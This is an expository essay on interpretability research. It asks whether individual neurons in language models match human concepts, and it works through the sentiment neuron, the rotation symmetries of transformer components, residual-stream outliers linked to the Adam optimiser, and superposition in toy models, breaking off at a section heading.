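# Whether single neurons in language models should be expected to match human concepts

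## What it means for a neuron to match a concept

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. As it processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and each position in such a list is a neuron. Most neurons show no pattern that a person could name, but some do. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier work on neurons that follow punctuation, grammatical number, emotional tone, or the natural or programming language of the text. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside such networks, disagree about what these matches show. The design and training of a model may cause single neurons to represent concepts, in which case one should expect to find more matches. Or the model may represent concepts as mixtures of many neurons,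 and the occasional match may be an accident of the coordinate system.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known match is in a model that predates today's systems. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network (a multiplicative LSTM) on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. They trained it only to predict the next byte, without sentiment labels. The network reads text one byte at a time and keeps a state of 4,096 numbers, which it updates at each step.

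To learn what the state contained, the researchers ran the finished model over labelled reviews and recorded the 4,096 numbers it held at the end of each one. They then fitted a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of those numbers to classify a review as positive or negative. They added an L1 penalty on the total absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them to zero. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), reports that the classifier used surprisingly few neurons and that one of them predicted sentiment very well by itself. On film reviews from IMDB, that neuron's final values formed two separate humps, one for each kind of review, and a single cut-off classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 neurons together. The neuron also affected what the model wrote. With its value fixed at 1, the model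 generated favourable reviews, and with its value fixed at −1, it generated unfavourable ones, though some of these still contained a kind sentence.

The small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% shows that the other 4,095 neurons add little once a classifier has the sentiment neuron. Radford and colleagues inferred that the sentiment neuron held almost everything the model retained about sentiment, but this doesn't follow, because the other neurons could hold the same information. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this by removing the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs and refitting the classifier. Accuracy fell from 92.28% to 91.77% on IMDB and rose slightly, from 91.76% to 91.87%, on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of single sentences from film reviews. The sentiment neuron alone scored 88.52% on those sentences. Donnelly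 and Roegiest also fitted classifiers to 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons, and most did better than the sentiment neuron.

So the model represented sentiment in many places. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier but left the language model intact, so these experiments don't show how much the model itself relied on the neuron. Comparing one neuron with a classifier that uses 100 is also unfair, because the classifier can fit 100 weights to the labels. The remaining result is narrower than the original claim but still odd, because one coordinate out of 4,096, with only a cut-off fitted, came within a point of the whole state on IMDB.

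It is odd for a single neuron to carry sentiment because nothing in the task of predicting bytes seems to require it. A weighted sum of 300 neurons could carry sentiment just as exactly, and there are infinitely many such sums. Suppose that sentiment lay along a mixture unrelated to the individual neurons, so that its 4,096 weights were those of a random direction of length 1. A typical weight would then be 1/√4096, or 1/64, about 0.016. Even the largest weight would be only about 0.06, and the value of that neuron would mostly reflect other things.

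Radford and colleagues called it an open question why a single neuron carries sentiment, and they offered two guesses. One is that sentiment helps a great deal in predicting the text of a review. This may well be right, but it explains only why the model represents sentiment at all, not why one neuron carries it. Their other guess could explain the single neuron. The gates of an LSTM multiply the state element by element, which may favour representations that line up with the coordinates.

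### Neurons and directions in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which have no such recurrent state. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps one vector for each token, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this running vector and adds its own result to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the step as

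r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the residual stream after layer i, a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of the layer's attention block, which moves information between tokens, and m⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of its MLP block, which works on each token separately. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron. The block multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a final matrix to get back to the width of the residual stream. The numbers after the nonlinear function and before the final matrix are the MLP activations. What comes out of the final matrix, m⁽ⁱ⁾, is the MLP output.

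In the broad sense, a neuron is one coordinate of any layer's activations, as the sentiment neuron is. For transformers, "neuron" here means a single MLP activation unless stated otherwise. A direction is any weighted combination of coordinates, with weights whose squares add up to 1 by convention. Its value on a given text is the weighted sum of the coordinates' values. A single neuron is also a direction, with weight 1 on its own coordinate and 0 on the others. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as favourable sentiment. This discussion is mostly about features that a person can name.

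### Two features, two neurons

A basis is a set of axes used to write every activation vector as a list of numbers. The model stores its activations along its native axes, one per neuron. A rotation replaces these with other axes but keeps the vectors' lengths and the angles between them.

Take a layer with two neurons and two features, favourable sentiment (s) and French text (f). In the aligned case neuron 1 equals s and neuron 2 equals f. Now turn the arrangement by 45 degrees:

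neuron 1 = 0.71 s + 0.71 f

neuron 2 = −0.71 s + 0.71 f

The weight 0.71 is 1/√2, which keeps the lengths as they were.

| Text | Aligned: neuron 1, neuron 2 | Turned: neuron 1, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable, English | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Neutral, French | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Favourable, French | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |

In the aligned layer, a person who watched neuron 1 would correctly call it a sentiment neuron. In the turned layer, the same person would see it take the value 0.71 for both a happy English review and a neutral French one, and would have no name for it. Neuron 2 would be even harder to name, because it outputs 0 on a text that has both features. No information is lost, though, since 0.71 × neuron 1 − 0.71 × neuron 2 gives back s, and 0.71 × neuron 1 + 0.71 × neuron 2 gives back f. If the next step in the network takes weighted sums, turning its weights by the same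 angle keeps the network's output the same.

The example also shows why the L1 penalty mattered in 2017. A classifier for s needs the weights (1, 0) in the aligned layer, which give an L1 penalty of 1, and (0.71, −0.71) in the turned layer, which give 1.41. An L2 penalty, which sums the squared weights, is 1 in both cases. The L1 penalty therefore favours classifiers that use few neurons, where such classifiers exist. It could not have created the sentiment neuron, because the language model was already trained when the researchers fitted the classifier. But if someone had first rotated the 4,096 numbers at random, the same procedure would probably have found no sentiment neuron, although a classifier with enough labels could still have detected the sentiment.

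Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe a network whose weight matrix rotates a two-dimensional input by 20 degrees, so that each of the two hidden units mixes the network's two arguments. A search for one argument per unit fails. When the hidden representation is rotated back by 20 degrees, the search succeeds completely. Each new axis holds one argument, and interventions on that axis change the network's behaviour exactly as a change in the argument should. They conclude that the earlier failure was spurious, because the choice of axes had been arbitrary.

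The argument depends on that last premise, which does not hold everywhere. Some axes are a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture or the training treats them differently from other directions, usually because an operation works on each coordinate separately. Arora and colleagues give the MLP activations as an example, since the nonlinear function acts on each neuron by itself, and contrast them with the MLP outputs, on which no such function acts directly. Later weights cannot simply make up for a rotation of the MLP activations, because the rotation would change the numbers the nonlinear function receives. The nonlinear function could therefore cause neurons to differ from mixtures of neurons in such a layer.

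De Varda and colleagues point out that if the axes are arbitrary, studying individual neurons reveals nothing that studying random directions would not. If the axes are privileged, the standard ways of comparing two networks would miss a real agreement between their neurons, because they use only the distances between activation vectors.

### An older doubt

The suspicion that concepts need not match single units is older than language models. Paul Smolensky put it forward in a 1986 chapter on how to interpret "PDP models" (short for parallel distributed processing), the name then used for networks of many simple units working in parallel. According to Geiger and colleagues' summary, he proposed viewing a network's activity along axes that do not coincide with its units, because these may reveal interpretable structure that the units themselves do not show. The turned layer above is such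 a case, and looking along other axes is the remedy. Arora and colleagues cite the chapter in the first sentence of their paper as the source of the view they go on to qualify.

The way networks learn gives a reason to take the doubt seriously. Smolensky, in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), observed that hidden units represent neither inputs nor outputs, so even training never specifies what their values should be. Training compares the network's outputs with the right answers and adjusts the weights. Any arrangement of the hidden units that gives equally good outputs therefore meets the training objective equally well.

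This shows that a network need not represent each concept with a single unit, but it gives no reason to think that it won't. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) makes a stronger argument: in a distributed representation, every unit helps represent every content, so there is no prior reason to expect any single unit to have its own meaning. That follows if the representation is distributed this thoroughly, but whether this is true of a given layer of a given model is the point in dispute. The paper also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of such networks, who wrote in 1986 that units might "correspond to conceptual primitives, or they may have no particular meaning as individuals".

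### Three claims about one neuron

Someone who says a neuron matches a concept may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The claim that a neuron matches a concept may mean that the neuron follows a nameable concept more closely than a random direction in the same activation space would. It may instead mean that the neuron responds only to that concept. Researchers call such a neuron monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated features polysemantic. Or the claim may mean that independently trained models develop a neuron with the same pattern of responses.

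A neuron can fit a concept well without being exclusive to it. Imagine a neuron in a layer of 4,096 that has weight 0.6 on sentiment, 0.6 on French text, and small weights on many other features. It is polysemantic, but its weight on sentiment is almost forty times the 0.016 typical of a random direction, which could not be explained if the layer's neurons were arbitrary axes. De Varda and colleagues argue more generally that a neuron that codes for several things may still align with some of them far more than chance would predict. They are responding to the many researchers who take the abundance of polysemantic neurons as support for the view that only directions carry meaning. These researchers look for such directions with tools like sparse autoencoders, which are added networks that rewrite activations using a few active units from a large learned set. A neuron could also be exclusive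 to a concept without fitting it better than chance. If sentiment dominated a layer so heavily that nearly every direction followed it, a neuron there could respond to sentiment alone and still match it no better than a random mixture would.

Whether a neuron recurs across models is a separate question from whether it matches a concept. De Varda and colleagues note that one can test recurrence without knowing what the neurons mean, by checking whether one model's neurons correlate with another's over the same sentences. Two models might share a neuron that nobody can name. Conversely, one training run might produce a model that represents sentiment with a single neuron, while a second run produces an equally good predictor that spreads it over fifty.

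The evidence on the sentiment neuron differs across the three criteria. Its fit is striking, but neither Radford and colleagues nor Donnelly and Roegiest compared it with single random directions, and Donnelly and Roegiest found other neurons that were nearly as accurate individually. Neither group tested exclusiveness. The experiments show that the neuron responds to sentiment, at least in reviews, but showing that it responds to nothing else would require running the model on many other kinds of text and examining everything that activates it. There is some direct evidence for recurrence. Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the model and again found one strongly predictive neuron, but with the sign reversed, so that high values went with negative reviews. They report that a reproduction by Nvidia had the same reversal. They took this to mean that such neurons are a product of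 the network's architecture rather than a one-off. That conclusion is reasonable for models trained the same way, but much less secure for a transformer, which has no LSTM gates and is trained on a far wider range of text than product reviews.

Whether a neuron should be expected to match a concept depends first on whether the architecture or the training treats that neuron's axis differently from a mixture of coordinates. If neither does, the match may be no more than the best result of a search through thousands of neurons. If one does, the next question is whether theory predicts one concept on that axis. It may predict several, particularly when a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is known as superposition. A researcher can then measure whether the neuron fits the concept better than axes obtained by rotating the same activations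 at random. If it does, and the architecture singles out no coordinate in that layer, something else must explain the advantage, so the researcher has reason to return to the first question and look at training, the obvious candidate.

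## Which coordinates of a language model are special and which are arbitrary

We can work out without running a model whether its architecture makes some axes special. The test is whether, after rotating the activations at some point in the network, we can change the neighbouring weights to compensate on every possible text. If we can, the architecture gives the original axes no advantage over the rotated ones. Otherwise, the original axes are special. The answer differs between parts of a transformer.

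### Rotating the residual stream

The rotation is a square matrix R whose transpose Rᵀ reverses it, so RᵀR leaves every vector unchanged. We want to build a second model that makes the same predictions as the original but whose residual stream holds Rr wherever the original's holds r.

Output matrices add vectors to the stream. They are the embedding matrix, which supplies the first vector for each token, and the final matrix of every attention and MLP block. Input matrices take the stream as their input. They are the first matrices of every block and the unembedding matrix, which turns the last vector into a score for each possible next token. If we replace every output matrix Wₒᵤₜ with RWₒᵤₜ and every input matrix Wᵢₙ with WᵢₙRᵀ, and ignore normalisation for now, the computation runs as follows.

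1. The embedding matrix supplies Rr⁽⁰⁾ instead of r⁽⁰⁾.
2. The input matrix of the first block cancels the rotation, because WᵢₙRᵀRr⁽⁰⁾ = Wᵢₙr⁽⁰⁾. Everything inside the block goes on exactly as before.
3. The output matrix of that block adds Ra⁽¹⁾ where it used to add a⁽¹⁾. The stream now holds Rr⁽⁰⁾ + Ra⁽¹⁾ = R(r⁽⁰⁾ + a⁽¹⁾), which is the old stream, rotated.
4. The same happens at every later block.
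5. The unembedding matrix cancels the rotation one last time and gives the same scores as the original model.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, applied this invariance to interpretability, concluding that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, later stated the invariance as a theorem and proved it by stepping through the model in much the same way.

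The third step works only if every block uses the same R. If one block instead added Sm, where S is a different rotation, the sum Rr + Sm would not in general be a rotation of r + m. *ARO* (2026) states that the embeddings, all the layers and the output head must share one rotation. We can therefore choose the stream's axes freely, but the choice must be the same throughout the model.

Model compression also provides practical evidence for this freedom. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the activations that pass between the blocks of a trained model so that most of their variation fell on some of the coordinates, then deleted the coordinates with the least variation. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLAMA-2 70B and OPT 66B, and both models kept 99% of their original performance on tasks given without examples. The smaller Phi-2 kept 90%. This method could hardly work if the original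 coordinates did something that rotated ones cannot.

### What normalisation changes

Real transformers normalise the stream before each block uses it, and the derivation holds only if this step commutes with rotation, meaning that the order of the two makes no difference. One common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates:

RMSNorm(r) = r / √((r₁² + … + r_d²) / d)

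where d is the width of the stream. The sum of squares is the squared length of the vector, and a rotation preserves lengths. RMSNorm therefore divides Rr by the same number as r, and RMSNorm(Rr) = R · RMSNorm(r).

Many implementations then multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor, called a gain. This step depends on the axes, since two coordinates may have different gains. But an input matrix comes next, and multiplying coordinate 7 by its gain has the same effect as multiplying column 7 of that matrix by that gain. One can therefore move all the gains into the matrix and set them to 1 before rotating. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models with 4-bit numbers, does this.

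LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates at the start and adds a learned offset at the end. Subtracting the mean does not commute with rotation. For example, the vector (1, 1) has a mean of 1, and subtracting it leaves (0, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (0, 1.41), which has a mean of 0.71, and subtracting that leaves (−0.71, 0.71). *KroQuant* (2026) measured how far several normalisation methods depart from commuting under a random rotation. The largest deviation was 0.0000017 for RMSNorm, which is rounding error, and 0.92 for LayerNorm.

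This failure matters less than one might expect from the number. Subtracting the mean removes only the part of a vector that lies along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). LayerNorm singles out that direction, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, but the direction is an equal mixture of all the coordinates, so it doesn't make any one of them special. Ashkboos and colleagues also show that the mean can be subtracted earlier. They build the subtraction into the embedding matrix and every output matrix, so that the stream always has a mean of zero, and move the gains into the input matrices. This produces an RMSNorm model that gives the same outputs as the LayerNorm model and can then undergo any rotation.

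### Queries, keys and values

An attention block consists of several parallel heads. Each head computes three vectors per token from the stream: a query q, a key k and a value v. For each token, the head takes a weighted average of the values, with weights determined by the inner products of that token's query with the keys. It then multiplies this average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream.

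Rotating the queries and keys of a head by the same matrix A changes none of the inner products, since (Aq)·(Ak) = q·k. The inner products also stay the same if the queries are multiplied by any invertible matrix, even one that stretches some directions and squeezes others, and the keys by the inverse of its transpose. The values can likewise be multiplied by any invertible matrix, because no nonlinear function acts on them before the output matrix, which can undo the change. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts both pairs, queries with keys and values with outputs, in the most permissive of its four classes of symmetry. The changes must stay within one head, because each head computes its own attention weights.

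In models that normalise queries and keys with learned gains, the symmetry is no longer exact, so Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, removed that normalisation from his test models. Many current models also mark a token's position by rotating fixed pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the position. An arbitrary rotation would break up those pairs. Neither the normalisation nor the position marking affects the value vectors.

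### Why the argument fails inside the MLP

ReLU, the simplest nonlinear function commonly used in MLP blocks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose two neurons receive the numbers z = (1, −1), and consider a rotation by 45 degrees.

Rotating (1, −1) counterclockwise by 45° gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the same rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71).

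The results differ, so ReLU does not commute with rotation. The rotated block computes a different function whatever its final matrix, as a second input, z = (1, −2), shows. ReLU again gives (1, 0), so the original block produces the same output for both inputs. If we rotate before ReLU, the second input becomes (2.12, −0.71) and then (2.12, 0), while the first gave (1.41, 0). Any matrix will turn (2.12, 0) into an output one and a half times as large as the one for (1.41, 0), so it cannot give both inputs the same output unless that output is zero.

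One can still rotate the MLP activations after the nonlinear function, as long as a later step reverses the rotation. *DartQuant* (2025), another method for running models with low-precision numbers, does this and builds the reversal into the final matrix. But the forward rotation has to remain an extra step, because the nonlinear function prevents the block's first matrix from absorbing it. An ordinary MLP block has no such step, so its weights alone could not produce the rotated activations.

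Some changes to an MLP block's weights leave its output the same. One can reorder its neurons, along with the matching rows of the first matrix and columns of the final one. With ReLU, one can also double the weights into a neuron and halve the weights out of it, because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for every positive c. This rescaling fails for GELU, a smooth function common in transformers, for which Theus and colleagues allow only reordering. For ReLU, they also allow splitting a neuron into two copies that share its input, say 30% and 70%, and whose outputs add up to the original. Many newer models use gated MLPs, where each activation is the product of two numbers, only one of which has passed through a nonlinear function. There one can flip the sign of the other number and of the outgoing weights, so whether such a neuron takes positive or negative values for its concept is arbitrary.

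None of these changes mixes two different neurons, and in that sense a single MLP neuron is a real unit of the architecture. Theus and colleagues provide some evidence that these are the right symmetries for trained models. They aligned independently trained GPT-2 models by rotating the whole residual stream, reordering the MLP neurons and matching the attention heads. Averaging the weights of two unrelated models normally produces a model that performs badly, but after this alignment they found paths of weighted averages between the models along which the loss rose little or not at all. Reordering alone often does not achieve this.

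The MLP outputs, by contrast, are in the coordinates of the residual stream and rotate along with it.

| Activations | What one may do to the axes without changing the model's output | Does the architecture single out coordinates? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Any rotation, the same one at every layer | No; LayerNorm singles out one direction, but it is an equal mix of all coordinates |
| Queries and keys | Any invertible change within a head, matched between the two | No, unless the model normalises them with gains or encodes position in pairs of coordinates |
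| Values | Any invertible change within a head | No |
| MLP activations | Reordering; with ReLU also positive rescaling and splitting | Yes |
| MLP outputs | The rotation of the residual stream | No |

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) also treat the coordinates of transformer MLPs as privileged and those of the residual stream as arbitrary. They usually use the word "neuron" only for privileged coordinates, because they think it makes no sense to ask whether the others are interpretable. On this theory, searching the individual coordinates of a residual stream should turn up nothing that searching random directions would not.

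### Outliers in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) pointed out in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that this conflicts with the symmetry argument. If features lie along arbitrary directions in a stream with d coordinates, each should contribute only about 1/√d of its size to a typical coordinate, which is about 3% when d is 1,280. A feature large enough to push one coordinate to an extreme value would therefore normally push hundreds of others about as far.

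They examined a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. They ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through it and recorded which coordinates ever produced an outlier, defined as a value above 6 or below −6. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 such coordinates, and the outliers grew from earlier layers to later ones.

A threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so Elhage and colleagues also wanted a measure without one, and they chose kurtosis. For a list of numbers x with mean x̄, it is

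kurtosis = average of (x − x̄)⁴ / (average of (x − x̄)²)²

Because of the fourth power, a few extreme values raise the kurtosis a great deal. Numbers drawn from a normal distribution, or bell curve, have a kurtosis of 3. The researchers calculated the kurtosis of the stream's 1,280 coordinates at each token, then averaged the results over many tokens. The measure thus compares coordinates with one another on the same token rather than following one coordinate across texts.

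If the axes are arbitrary, the kurtosis should be near 3, the value for a normal distribution. The standard way to pick a random direction is to draw each coordinate independently from a normal distribution and then scale the vector to length 1, so the coordinates of a random direction look like normal draws. An activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, and a weighted sum of independent normal draws is also normal. Its coordinates should therefore follow a bell curve, regardless of how many features are active or how strong they are.

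Suppose a vector has 1,279 coordinates drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one coordinate equal to 20. The average square is about 1.31 and the average fourth power about 128, so the kurtosis is 128/1.31², or roughly 74. A random rotation spreads the large value over all 1,280 coordinates, which brings the kurtosis back to about 3.

The trained model's activations resembled the vector with the outlier. Their kurtosis was far above 3, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers applied one fixed random rotation to them. The native axes of the model's residual stream therefore differed from random ones, although its architecture gave no evident reason to expect this. A kurtosis of 3 wouldn't have proved that no axes were special, because aligned features would also give 3 if their own strengths followed a bell curve.

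### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

LayerNorm does not appear to cause the heavy-tailed activations, although it is the only operation on the residual stream that depends on the axes. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a version of LayerNorm that does not subtract the mean and uses a single gain for all coordinates, so it acts the same way in any rotated basis. The model trained as well as one with standard LayerNorm, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

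The other suspected cause was rounding. Computers store activations with limited precision, and adding a small number to a very large one loses digits of the small one. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that a model might therefore do better to keep large features on their own coordinates. Elhage and colleagues first tested this by rotating the finished model, matrix by matrix, as in the derivation above. If precision depended on the native axes, the rotations should have raised the loss. They did tend to raise it, but by tiny amounts compared with the baseline of about 3.02 nats (the unit of the loss), and by much less than changing the random seed does.

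That left the possibility that rounding matters during training. They therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. One model used the same rotation for every block, and the other gave every connection to the stream its own rotation. Both reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary model, and the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3 in both.

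In the model with one shared rotation, the researchers also measured the activations after the rotation, just before they entered the MLP, in the coordinates of the block's own weights. The heavy tails were back, about as strong as in the ordinary model. In the model with separate rotations, only slight tails appeared, mostly in early layers. The outliers thus follow the coordinates of the weights rather than those of the stream, and they become large only when all the blocks store their weights in the same coordinates. Rounding in the stream would have produced the opposite pattern.

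### Adam's step sizes

One thing that does work in the coordinates of the weights is the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts them during training. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, which lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v), and changes the weight by an amount proportional to

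m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Weights with small gradients thus take steps about as large as weights with large ones.

This makes the direction of a step depend on the axes. For example, the gradient for two weights might be (3, 1). On Adam's first step, m is the gradient and √v is its absolute size, so Adam moves both weights by the same amount, along (1, 1). If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). Adam again moves along (1, 1) in the new axes, but that is the direction (1, 0) in the original ones. SGD would move along (3, 1) in the original axes in both cases. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) states that if two models differ only by a rotation of the residual stream and train on the same data in the same order, SGD keeps their outputs identical at every step and Adam does not.

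Singh confirmed a version of this inside attention heads. He trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. The two models in each pair started out computing the same function, but one had a random rotation applied to the queries and keys of each head. With Adam, their outputs separated at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as those of a pair that differed only by a perturbation of one part in ten million. By the end of training, the matrices that determine the attention scores differed by 56% of their size. Pairs stayed close when trained with SGD or with "scalar-Adam", a variant that divides all the gradients by one shared number instead of a separate one for each weight. Reordering the coordinates or changing their signs would not separate a pair under Adam, because Adam squares each entry of the gradient separately.

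Elhage and colleagues had blamed the Adam optimiser by elimination, because it was the strongest remaining operation they knew of that depends on the axes. They did not train a model with another optimiser, and they acknowledged that an unidentified mechanism might be responsible.

Two other researchers have since made that comparison with a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories. They report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, so that arbitrary axes score 0. It rose throughout training with Adam, ending above 100, but stayed near 0 with SGD plus momentum, whose updates, like those of plain SGD, don't depend on how the axes are rotated. The SGD model took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so a shorter training run cannot explain its lack of outliers.

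They consider the matter settled, and for this model it nearly is, since changing the optimiser removed the effect entirely. But the model is very small, the stories are very simple, and SGD differs from Adam in more than not singling out the axes, as the sixteenfold gap in steps shows. Scalar-Adam would be a cleaner comparison because it keeps Adam's adaptive step size but uses the same one for every coordinate. The experiment also leaves open how separate step sizes lead to a few enormous coordinates. The researchers say only that Adam "somehow" causes features to align. They also point out that SGD treats all directions alike, so features end up far from the axes because almost all directions are, not because SGD pushes them away.

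Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, belongs with SGD in Singh's classification. If the explanation is right, a model trained with Muon throughout should have a residual stream with a kurtosis much closer to 3.

Some evidence suggests that Adam benefits from the particular axes of the parameter space. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found that Adam trains transformers less well when the parameter space is randomly rotated. Elhage and colleagues saw no such loss, most likely because their rotations mixed only the coordinates of the residual stream, whereas a random rotation of the parameters can also mix the weights of different MLP neurons. If so, the axes that help Adam are not those of the residual stream.

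### The activation function as a cause

Adam cannot be the only cause of alignment. The architecture itself singles out the neurons in the MLP activations, but the symmetry argument shows only that features may align with them. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested whether the nonlinear function by itself draws activations towards its axes. An ordinary network can't be used to test this, because the function acts along the same coordinates in which the network stores everything else. Bird therefore designed activation functions that act along other axes. One of them applies tanh (a smooth function that maps numbers to between −1 and 1) to each coordinate of a rotated system instead of to each neuron.

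He trained small autoencoders with these functions on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small photographs). An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce an image after passing it through a narrow middle layer. To exclude other causes, he used gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam, and no normalisation. He also left out the activation function directly before the middle layer, where he measured, so that it could not force the values there into a particular shape.

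The measurement involves rotating a cone through a full circle in the plane spanned by two axes and calculating the share of activation vectors that fall inside the cone at each angle. If the activations cluster around the axes, this share rises each time the cone passes an axis. Bird's main tests used a cone that extended about 26 degrees on either side of its centre.

Before training, the counts were low and showed no such pattern, but afterward they rose and fell in step with the axes of the activation function. In a small MNIST network with ten neurons, Bird repeated the measurement with random axes and with the network's ordinary coordinates, and neither gave a comparable signal. The activations had moved to the activation function's axes, even though the network did not store its numbers in those coordinates. The clustering was uneven, with the count varying by up to about 90% of the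 images in some planes and staying close to zero in many others.

This is good evidence that an activation function can cause alignment without help from the optimiser, and Bird's control for the ordinary coordinates is better than anything available for language models. But the networks are tiny and process images. Language models have many more features to fit in, so the effect may not be as strong there. Axis alignment also grows during the training of Pythia, a family of open language models, but this doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, since the optimiser and the activation function can both take effect only during training.

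### Special axes without meanings

An axis can be special without representing anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* treats a privileged basis as the minimum needed to ask whether neurons match features, and adds that features often don't align with that basis.

Whether a coordinate in the residual stream has outlier values is a separate question from whether it matches a human concept. A coordinate that took the value 20 on every token of every text would dominate the kurtosis, but it would reveal nothing about any text because it never changes. If another coordinate were 0.5 on French text and 0 on everything else, it would be a perfect French neuron and barely affect the kurtosis. Elhage and colleagues distinguished what the outliers represent from why they lie on the axes, and investigated only the second question. They concluded that the alignment is more of a side effect than something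 the model needs. Their rotated models support this conclusion, since they predicted text equally well without aligned axes in the stream.

To look for meanings, Bird hand-picked three axes of the activation function in a larger CIFAR network and examined which classes of photograph gave high or low values on each. One seemed to separate scenes with sea or sky from scenes on land, another separated vehicles from pets, and a third may have followed round, eye-like shapes, perhaps including car headlights. He calls these readings subjective and the results preliminary. Other neurons in the same network showed no such differences between classes, although the activation function acted on all of them in the same way.

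A direction can also have a clear meaning without being an axis. Guda studies the residual stream direction for the token the model is about to predict, given by that token's row of the unembedding matrix. Rotating the stream rotates this direction too, so its role does not depend on the coordinates. Guda finds that it lies 84 to 87 degrees from the directions along which the stream varies most, and takes this as a sign that most of the variation points away from the prediction. The angle alone is weak evidence for this, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually lie within about a degree of perpendicular. If anything, the prediction direction is a little closer to the main directions of variation than would be expected by chance.

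The MLP activations are the natural place to start looking for neurons that match concepts, because both known causes of alignment, the nonlinear function and Adam, favour the same axes there. Researchers who trace circuits have also found that the choice between these activations and the MLP outputs matters. But an MLP layer typically has only about four neurons for each coordinate of the residual stream, and the model may have many more features to represent than the layer has neurons.

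## Whether theory predicts one concept per neuron or several

The nonlinear function makes each MLP neuron's axis special, but it doesn't determine what the neuron responds to. In their work on toy models, Elhage and colleagues describe two opposing influences. Having special axes, called a privileged basis, encourages features to line up with neurons, while having too few neurons for the features encourages features to overlap. Which influence prevails depends largely on how often the features occur and how much each one helps with the task.

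### More features than dimensions

A layer with m neurons can represent at most m features if their directions are all perpendicular. It can represent many more if the directions overlap slightly, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m. Representing more features than neurons in this way is called superposition. It causes interference, in which an active feature makes the features that overlap with it seem slightly active too.

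Interference does little harm if features are rarely active together, and many features of text are very rare. Elhage and colleagues mention that language models contain information about people with a modest public presence, including several of the researchers. Such people presumably come up less than once in a million tokens, so a neuron devoted to one of them would almost always be inactive.

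To find out when superposition pays, they trained small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. The simplest of these networks computes

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is a list of n feature values. The matrix W compresses x to a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i, and multiplying h by Wᵀ gives its dot product with each of these directions. Adding a bias b and applying ReLU gives x′, the network's reconstruction of x. Each feature is 0 with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance, which stands for how much that feature would help in a real task.

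Without the ReLU, such a network performs best when it represents the m most important features and ignores the rest. With the ReLU, the solution depends on how sparse the features are. Given five features and two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important features when all five were always active. When features were 0 in 80% of cases, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When they were 0 in 90% of cases, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

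The ReLU matters because it removes negative interference. If two features point in opposite directions, activating only one gives the other a negative value. The ReLU replaces that value with 0, which is correct for an inactive feature.

### Three features in two dimensions

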